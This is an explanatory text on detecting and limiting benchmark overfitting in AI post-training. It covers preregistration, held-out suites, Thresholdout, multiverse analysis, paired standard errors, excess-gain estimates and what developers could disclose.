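A developer can make its main decisions before seeing results, hold back some tests until the recipe is finished, and then compare the gains on those tests with the gains on the tests it used during development. The hypothetical bug-fixing team, with its 21 training runs, could take all three steps, though each has drawbacks.

### Writing the plan first

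Before its first run, the team writes down which decisions it will vary, when it will stop, how it will choose the final recipe, and which single result will measure success. For example, it might plan to stop after 21 runs or six weeks, submit the recipe with the highest development score, and judge it by its gain in pass rate on 1,000 unseen tasks. The plan should also set the limits on time and answer length and the rules for excluding broken tasks, because changing these later can change which recipe wins, as raising the answer limit did after the Athanor campaign.

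Preregistration means fixing a plan before seeing the results, and it convinces outsiders only if they can tell that the plan came first. A team that wants to keep its plan secret can publish a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) recorded a hash of its plan only in the team's private repository, so no outsider can confirm the date. Posting the hash on a public registry would have solved this with almost no effort.

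Plans also have to change. The preregistration for *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) comes with a ledger that timestamps every change made after the plan was frozen. For one experiment, the researchers disclose in the plan that three training runs came before the freeze and that they added ten more afterwards.

Google Research considers preregistration "in general too restrictive" for complex data analysis, and it is even harder in post-training, where a team may discover a faulty grader after work has begun. A workable plan lets the team experiment freely during development and fixes in advance only when to stop, how to choose the final recipe and how to test it. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) points out that even a plan followed exactly covers only one possible set of decisions.

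Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a stricter form of preregistration for studies that use a language model to label data. The researcher registers the prompts, settings and analysis, then runs them on the first eligible model that a company releases afterwards, so the prompts can't be tuned to that model. They tested this on two questions with known answers, including how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI (presumably none). Set-ups that produced a false finding on one model did not reproduce it on the next in 73.9% of cases for one question and 72.7% for the other. In a preregistered trial, six of seven such set-ups did not reproduce the false finding on the next model.

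A developer could freeze its recipe and promise to score it on the first eligible benchmark that someone else releases. The promise would have to define "eligible" precisely enough for an outsider to judge whether a new benchmark qualifies. The developer would also have to wait for that benchmark, which might be as faulty as SWE-bench Pro. Thomas and colleagues did not test this variant.

### Two suites that differ

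The team needs a development suite that it can run as often as it likes and an unseen suite that it runs only when the recipe is finished. New tasks from the same source can't reveal overfitting to that source, so the unseen suite should differ in source, format and harness. For example, the team could develop on Python bug reports and have a contractor write an unseen suite of feature requests and code reviews for projects in other languages.

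A smaller gain on such a suite is hard to interpret because its tasks differ from the development tasks in so many ways. It also helps to hold back some new tasks from the development suite's own source. Suppose the model gains 12 points on the development suite, 11 on new tasks from the same source, and 5 on the different suite. Overfitting to particular tasks can then explain only about one point of the seven-point shortfall. The rest must come from the change of source, format or harness.

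This is the most expensive step. At the prices Barber and Denain heard, 1,000 tasks would cost between $200,000 and $2 million. The suite also can't be reused indefinitely. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should treat a test as leaked as soon as anyone shares it online or sends it over a network. By that standard, sending the tasks to a competitor's model for comparison leaks them, so the team should do this last. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions, allows for leaks by dividing its questions into a public validation set, a hidden test set and a reserve.

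Even a secret test can contain clues to its answers. Sculley and colleagues describe a contest on detecting signals from space. The organisers had processed the files in order of their correct labels and left the timestamps in place, so entrants could work out the labels from the timestamps alone. Someone outside the team should look for such shortcuts before the team relies on its test suite.

### A log of every recipe and every look

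During development, the team records every recipe it trains, every checkpoint it scores, and every time someone looks at a result. Each entry should include what the person saw (a total score, results for individual tasks, or transcripts) and what the team decided next. Evaluation software can record most of this automatically.

Developers can use a log to see how weak the evidence for a decision was. *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents improve a model's training data, training method and harness, includes an example. The agent Qwen-3.8-Max tested whether to train on a wider range of software issues, 8,620 instead of 5,265. The new model solved 56 of 150 validation tasks and the earlier model solved 59, so the agent rejected the wider range. The new model had solved ten tasks that the earlier one failed, and failed 13 that the earlier one solved. If the two models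 were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about two thirds of the time. Keeping the earlier model was reasonable, but the result provides almost no evidence about whether wider coverage helps.

The log also records how many recipes the team compared, which the team needs to know to estimate the winner's curse. Logs from many teams could show how often ordinary development overfits a benchmark with several criteria, a question Allouah and Duchi leave open. But a log does not prevent overfitting, and it does not record what people learn elsewhere, for instance from a competitor's published results on the same benchmark.

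### One run on the unseen suite

After the team has chosen its recipe by the rule in its plan, it freezes the model and scores it once on the unseen suite. It should run the starting model on the suite beforehand to get a baseline and find faults in the graders. If a fault turns up only in the final run, the team has an excuse to change something and try again.

If the result is disappointing, the team still reports it. The team may then study the failures and improve the recipe, but this makes the suite a development suite, so the next release needs a new held-out suite. The team also cannot measure variation between seeds from a single training run.

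### The reusable holdout

A team that can't afford a new suite for every release can limit what it learns from an old one. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, present an algorithm for this called Thresholdout. It stands between the analyst and the holdout, and the analyst can use the training data freely. For each model or other quantity the analyst wants to check, Thresholdout does the following:

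1. It calculates the average score on the training data, E_t, and on the holdout, E_h.
2. It compares the difference |E_h − E_t| with a threshold T, for example 4 points, after adding random noise to the threshold.
3. If the difference is within the noisy threshold, it returns the training score E_t.
4. If the difference is larger, it returns the holdout score E_h with some noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget B.
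5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The table shows three invented queries with a starting budget of 10.

| Training score | Holdout score | Difference | Noisy threshold | Answer | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 61 | 1 | 4.3 | 62 | 10 |
| 66 | 63 | 3 | 3.8 | 66 | 10 |
| 71 | 63 | 8 | 4.1 | 63.4 | 9 |

When the training and holdout scores roughly agree, the analyst learns only that they agree, having already known the training score. The analyst sees a holdout score only when the two disagree. Added noise hides the effect of any single example on the answer, a property called differential privacy that also protects personal records in databases. This stops the analyst from fitting to chance patterns in the holdout data.

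Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on random data. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, took the 500 with the strongest training correlations, and combined them into a classifier. With an ordinary holdout, the classifier scored over 63% on both sets. Accessing the holdout through Thresholdout almost eliminated overfitting to it, although the reported accuracy could still be off by up to 4 percentage points because of the threshold. In a second experiment, 20 attributes were related to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

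Thresholdout's theory allows an enormous number of queries if few of them overfit, but it requires very large holdouts. By the paper's formula, 100 queries with a budget of 10 and an accuracy of 5 points would need about 55 million holdout examples for 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues say these settings are "not intended for direct application", and they used much looser ones in their experiments.

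After reinforcement learning, a model will usually do better on its training tasks than on new ones, even if nobody has overfitted anything, so most Thresholdout queries would exceed the threshold and use up the budget. The team could compare the holdout with its development suite instead, since the guarantee doesn't depend on where the first estimate comes from. But if each suite has 500 tasks, the two scores will differ by more than 4 points about a fifth of the time even without overfitting. Each query also requires training a model, which is expensive, and adaptivity adds little risk when a team trains only 21 models. Thresholdout is better suited to prompts, checkpoints and other choices that don't need retraining. Because the holdout and the first estimate must share a source, the method can't detect overfitting to that source.

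### Rerunning a comparison over many choices

A multiverse analysis tests whether a conclusion depends on one particular set of decisions. The researcher lists the defensible options for each decision, reruns the comparison under many combinations, and reports the spread of results instead of one number. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) describes 3,072 reanalyses of an earlier study, only six of which reproduced all four of the study's outcomes. In about a third of the reanalyses, at least one claim lost its statistical significance, and in another third, at least one was reversed.

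The number of combinations grows quickly. *Understanding and Supporting Debugging Workflows in Multiverse Analysis* (2022) notes that five decisions with four options each already produce 1,024. In *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022) run only a sample of combinations and fit a statistical model that predicts the results of the others. They choose the next runs that would most reduce the model's uncertainty. They used this method on a dispute over two training algorithms, SGD with momentum and Adam. With 96 combinations of settings, they found that SGD usually produced the better image classifier, but Adam did better when the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the classifier's parameters, was below about 0.001. Researchers who had each chosen one reasonable learning rate could have reached opposite conclusions.

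The invented team could test in this way whether mined bug reports make better training tasks than inserted bugs. With three options each for pass-rate limits, time limit, partial credit and seed, there are 81 settings, and comparing the two kinds of task in every setting would take 162 training runs. The team could instead pick 20 settings at random and do 40 runs on a small model. If mined reports produce the better model in 18 of the 20 settings, the choice is probably sound. If they do so in only 11, the team's original result probably depended on its other choices.

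Experiments on small models take less compute, but their results don't always hold for large models. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 14 sizes on 25 collections of text. Ranking the collections using models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two would produce the better billion-parameter model for about 80% of the 300 possible pairs. For some collections, the scores of billion-parameter models also varied between random seeds, with a standard deviation of up to 2 points.

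In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that a slightly higher learning rate could change which of two datasets looked better in tests on a small model. Comparing datasets under identical settings can mislead because each dataset has its own best settings, which developers will tune for the large model. The researchers recommend training the small models with a very low learning rate. Across 23 datasets, this raised the rank correlation between results from a 125-million-parameter model and a well-tuned billion-parameter model to above 0.95.

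Both studies are about pretraining. Reinforcement learning may be less predictable, because small models more often fail a task on every attempt.

Choosing which options to include in a multiverse analysis is itself a researcher degree of freedom. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) cautions that no multiverse is "correct" and that including many poorly justified alternatives can hide a real effect. The team should also evaluate its multiverse on more than one benchmark, since a conclusion that holds across 81 settings may still apply only to Python bug reports.

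### How many tasks a comparison needs

Suppose two models each solve about 60% of tasks, and the team tests them on separate samples of 500. The standard error of the difference between their scores is

√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4/500) ≈ 3.1 percentage points.

Reducing it to 1 point takes 0.48/0.01² = 4,800 tasks per model, almost ten times the size of SWE-bench Verified.

Testing both models on the same tasks reduces the number, because a hard task lowers both scores and cancels out of the difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

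SE_paired = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ × SE_A × SE_B),

where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two scores and ρ is the correlation between the models' results on individual tasks. When the two standard errors are equal, pairing multiplies the error of the difference by √(1 − ρ).

| Design | Standard error with 500 tasks | Tasks needed for 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Separate samples | 3.1 | 4,800 |
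| Same tasks, correlation 0.25 | 2.7 | 3,600 |
| Same tasks, correlation 0.5 | 2.2 | 2,400 |
| Same tasks, correlation 0.75 | 1.5 | 1,200 |

Comparing two models' scores task by task, as pairs, can decide whether a result is conclusive. *Benchmark Factory* (2026), which describes a system for building benchmarks automatically, froze its benchmarks and then compared two models on 552 fresh tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 65.8% and GPT-5.4 passed 60.5%, a gain of 5.3 points with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 8.9. Treating the scores as separate samples would have widened the interval to about −0.4 to 11.0, which would not have ruled out that the models were equally good.

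A team needs a standard error no larger than the gain divided by 2.8 to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain at the usual 5% significance level. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gain takes about 969 questions. This assumes a correlation of 0.5 and scores each question by the model's probability of answering correctly, which removes the randomness of a single attempt. If each task is instead scored as pass or fail on one attempt, as in the table, detecting the same gain takes about 2,100 tasks.

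Running a model several times on each task reduces the noise in its score, but only up to a point. DeepSWE, one of the newer coding benchmarks that Surge AI used, has only 113 tasks, and Epoch AI reports that scores on the DeepSWE leaderboard come from four attempts at each task. Miller gives an example in which a model's chances of solving the tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. In that example, four attempts per task halve the variance of the score compared with a single attempt. Even unlimited attempts would remove only two thirds of the variance, because the rest comes from which tasks are in the test.

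These formulas also assume that tasks are independent. Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one on a reading test where many questions share a passage. Bug reports from the same project may also be related. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small. A team can make these corrections with free tools such as the Python library described in *evalci* (2026), which also adjusts for the number of models compared.

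### Comparing known and fresh gains

With both suites scored, the team can measure how much of its gain is confined to the tests it watched. If K₀ and K₁ are the starting and trained models' scores on the known benchmark, and F₀ and F₁ are their scores on the fresh one, then

excess = (K₁ − K₀) − (F₁ − F₀).

Suppose the team's model rises from 60% to 72% on 500 known tasks and from 50% to 55% on 500 fresh ones. The gains are 12 and 5 points, so the excess is 7. On the known tasks, the trained model solves 90 that the starting model failed and fails 30 that it solved. On the fresh tasks, the numbers are 65 and 40. The standard error of each gain is

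√((a + b − (a − b)²)/n),

where a is the share of tasks newly solved and b the share newly failed. This gives 2.1 points for the known gain and 2.0 for the fresh one. The standard error of the excess is √(2.1² + 2.0²) ≈ 2.9, and its 95% interval runs from 1.2 to 12.8 points. The excess is unlikely to be zero, but it could be trivial or larger than the whole fresh gain.

With only 113 fresh tasks, the interval would run from −2.4 to 16.4 points. Because that range includes zero, the team could not tell whether there was any excess. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true excess of 7 points, it would need about 700 tasks in each suite. For an excess of 3 points, it would need about 3,800 in each.

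An excess can also arise because the fresh tasks are harder. In Recht and colleagues' account of skill and difficulty, improving a model's skill adds few points on a test that is far too hard for it. The table shows how much the team's model should gain on a fresh test if its skill improved as much there as on the known test.

| Starting score on the fresh test | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12.9 |
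| 20% | 10.4 |
| 5% | 4.4 |

The score on the fresh test started at 50%, so this kind of difficulty can't explain a gain of only 5 points. If the score had started at 5%, the difficulty would have explained nearly all of the excess.

Fresh tasks might also require skills that improve less with any kind of training. To check this, the team could train a control model with a recipe designed without reference to the known benchmark. If the control gains 8 points on the known tasks and 3 on the fresh ones, it has an excess of 5 points without any tuning, which leaves only 2 of the team's 7 points to attribute to the team's choices. With a standard error of about 4 points for that comparison, those 2 points could easily be chance. The control would also double the cost of the final training run, so few teams are likely to pay for one.

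Developers can check for overfitting by testing a model on altered versions of benchmark tasks, but they need a control to interpret a drop in score. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports two models' scores on 89 DeepSWE tasks and on versions with altered requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The paper suggests that both may have overfitted the familiar tasks, but the altered tasks may be harder, which could also explain why the two models fell by similar amounts. Kimi's lead over DeepSeek shrank from 8.0 to 5.5 points, a change well within chance for 89 tasks. A model released before DeepSWE existed could serve as the control, because its drop in score would show how much harder the altered tasks are.

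### What outsiders can do

Outsiders don't know the training recipe and often lack the starting model, but they can compare a model's results across groups of benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes sorting benchmarks into nine that laboratories had optimised for and ten that they had not. The researchers estimated each model's ability separately from each group, then repeated the procedure many times to see how large a difference to expect by chance. The sorting is the weak point because outsiders have to guess which benchmarks a laboratory monitored.

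*One Offset, Many Models* (2026) groups benchmarks by a more objective criterion, their text overlap with a public training collection. Across 27 released models, the extra gain over a reference version averaged 6.9 points on the seven benchmarks with high overlap and 5.0 on the rest, and 21 of the models gained more on the high-overlap benchmarks. This pattern fits overfitting or contamination, but the difference is small and could also mean that the training data covers those subjects better.

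A benchmark's operator can make overfitting easier to detect by publishing some of the questions and keeping the rest hidden. *NitiBench+* drew its public and hidden questions by the same procedure, so neither set should be much harder than the other. A model that does much better on the public questions has probably been trained on them or tuned to them.

Outsiders can also look for memorised tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned hidden grading rules missing from its instructions on nine of 63 command-line tasks, while its predecessor did so on one. Given a few examples from a benchmark, the base model ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other test questions with their answers, including 96% of the coding test HumanEval. When the researchers counted every leaked item as wrong, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from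 first to last of four models. That penalty is harsh, because the model might have solved some of those items anyway. A developer who builds on someone else's base model should run this check first, since training can bring out memorised answers.

If a developer releases its model's weights, outsiders can also apply train-before-test.

### What developers could disclose

None of these checks reveals how many recipes a developer tried. A short statement would help, such as "We scored 40 recipes on SWE-bench Verified, released the best, and ran three other benchmarks once each after freezing it." At a 60% pass rate and a correlation of 0.75 between recipes, a reader could then estimate that luck had inflated the Verified score by about 2.4 points, and could trust the other three scores more. Results for individual tasks would let readers make paired comparisons and estimate the correlation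 themselves.

Some reporting templates already cover part of this. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) provides a template in which developers state whether they evaluated earlier versions or checkpoints without reporting the results, when they ran each evaluation, and how they dealt with the risk that unfavourable results stay unpublished. It also mentions publishing hashes of private preregistrations. None of this would reveal the training data or methods, so developers have less commercial reason to keep it secret than they do for the data and methods themselves.

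Developers have nonetheless been disclosing less. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that average scores fell on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on what they publish, and that developers were most secretive about training data and computing power. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of dangerous capabilities, allows a compromise for sensitive details: an outside party can inspect them and vouch for the result. An auditor could check a developer's log in the same way and publish only the number of recipes, the benchmarks the developer watched and the date it froze the model.
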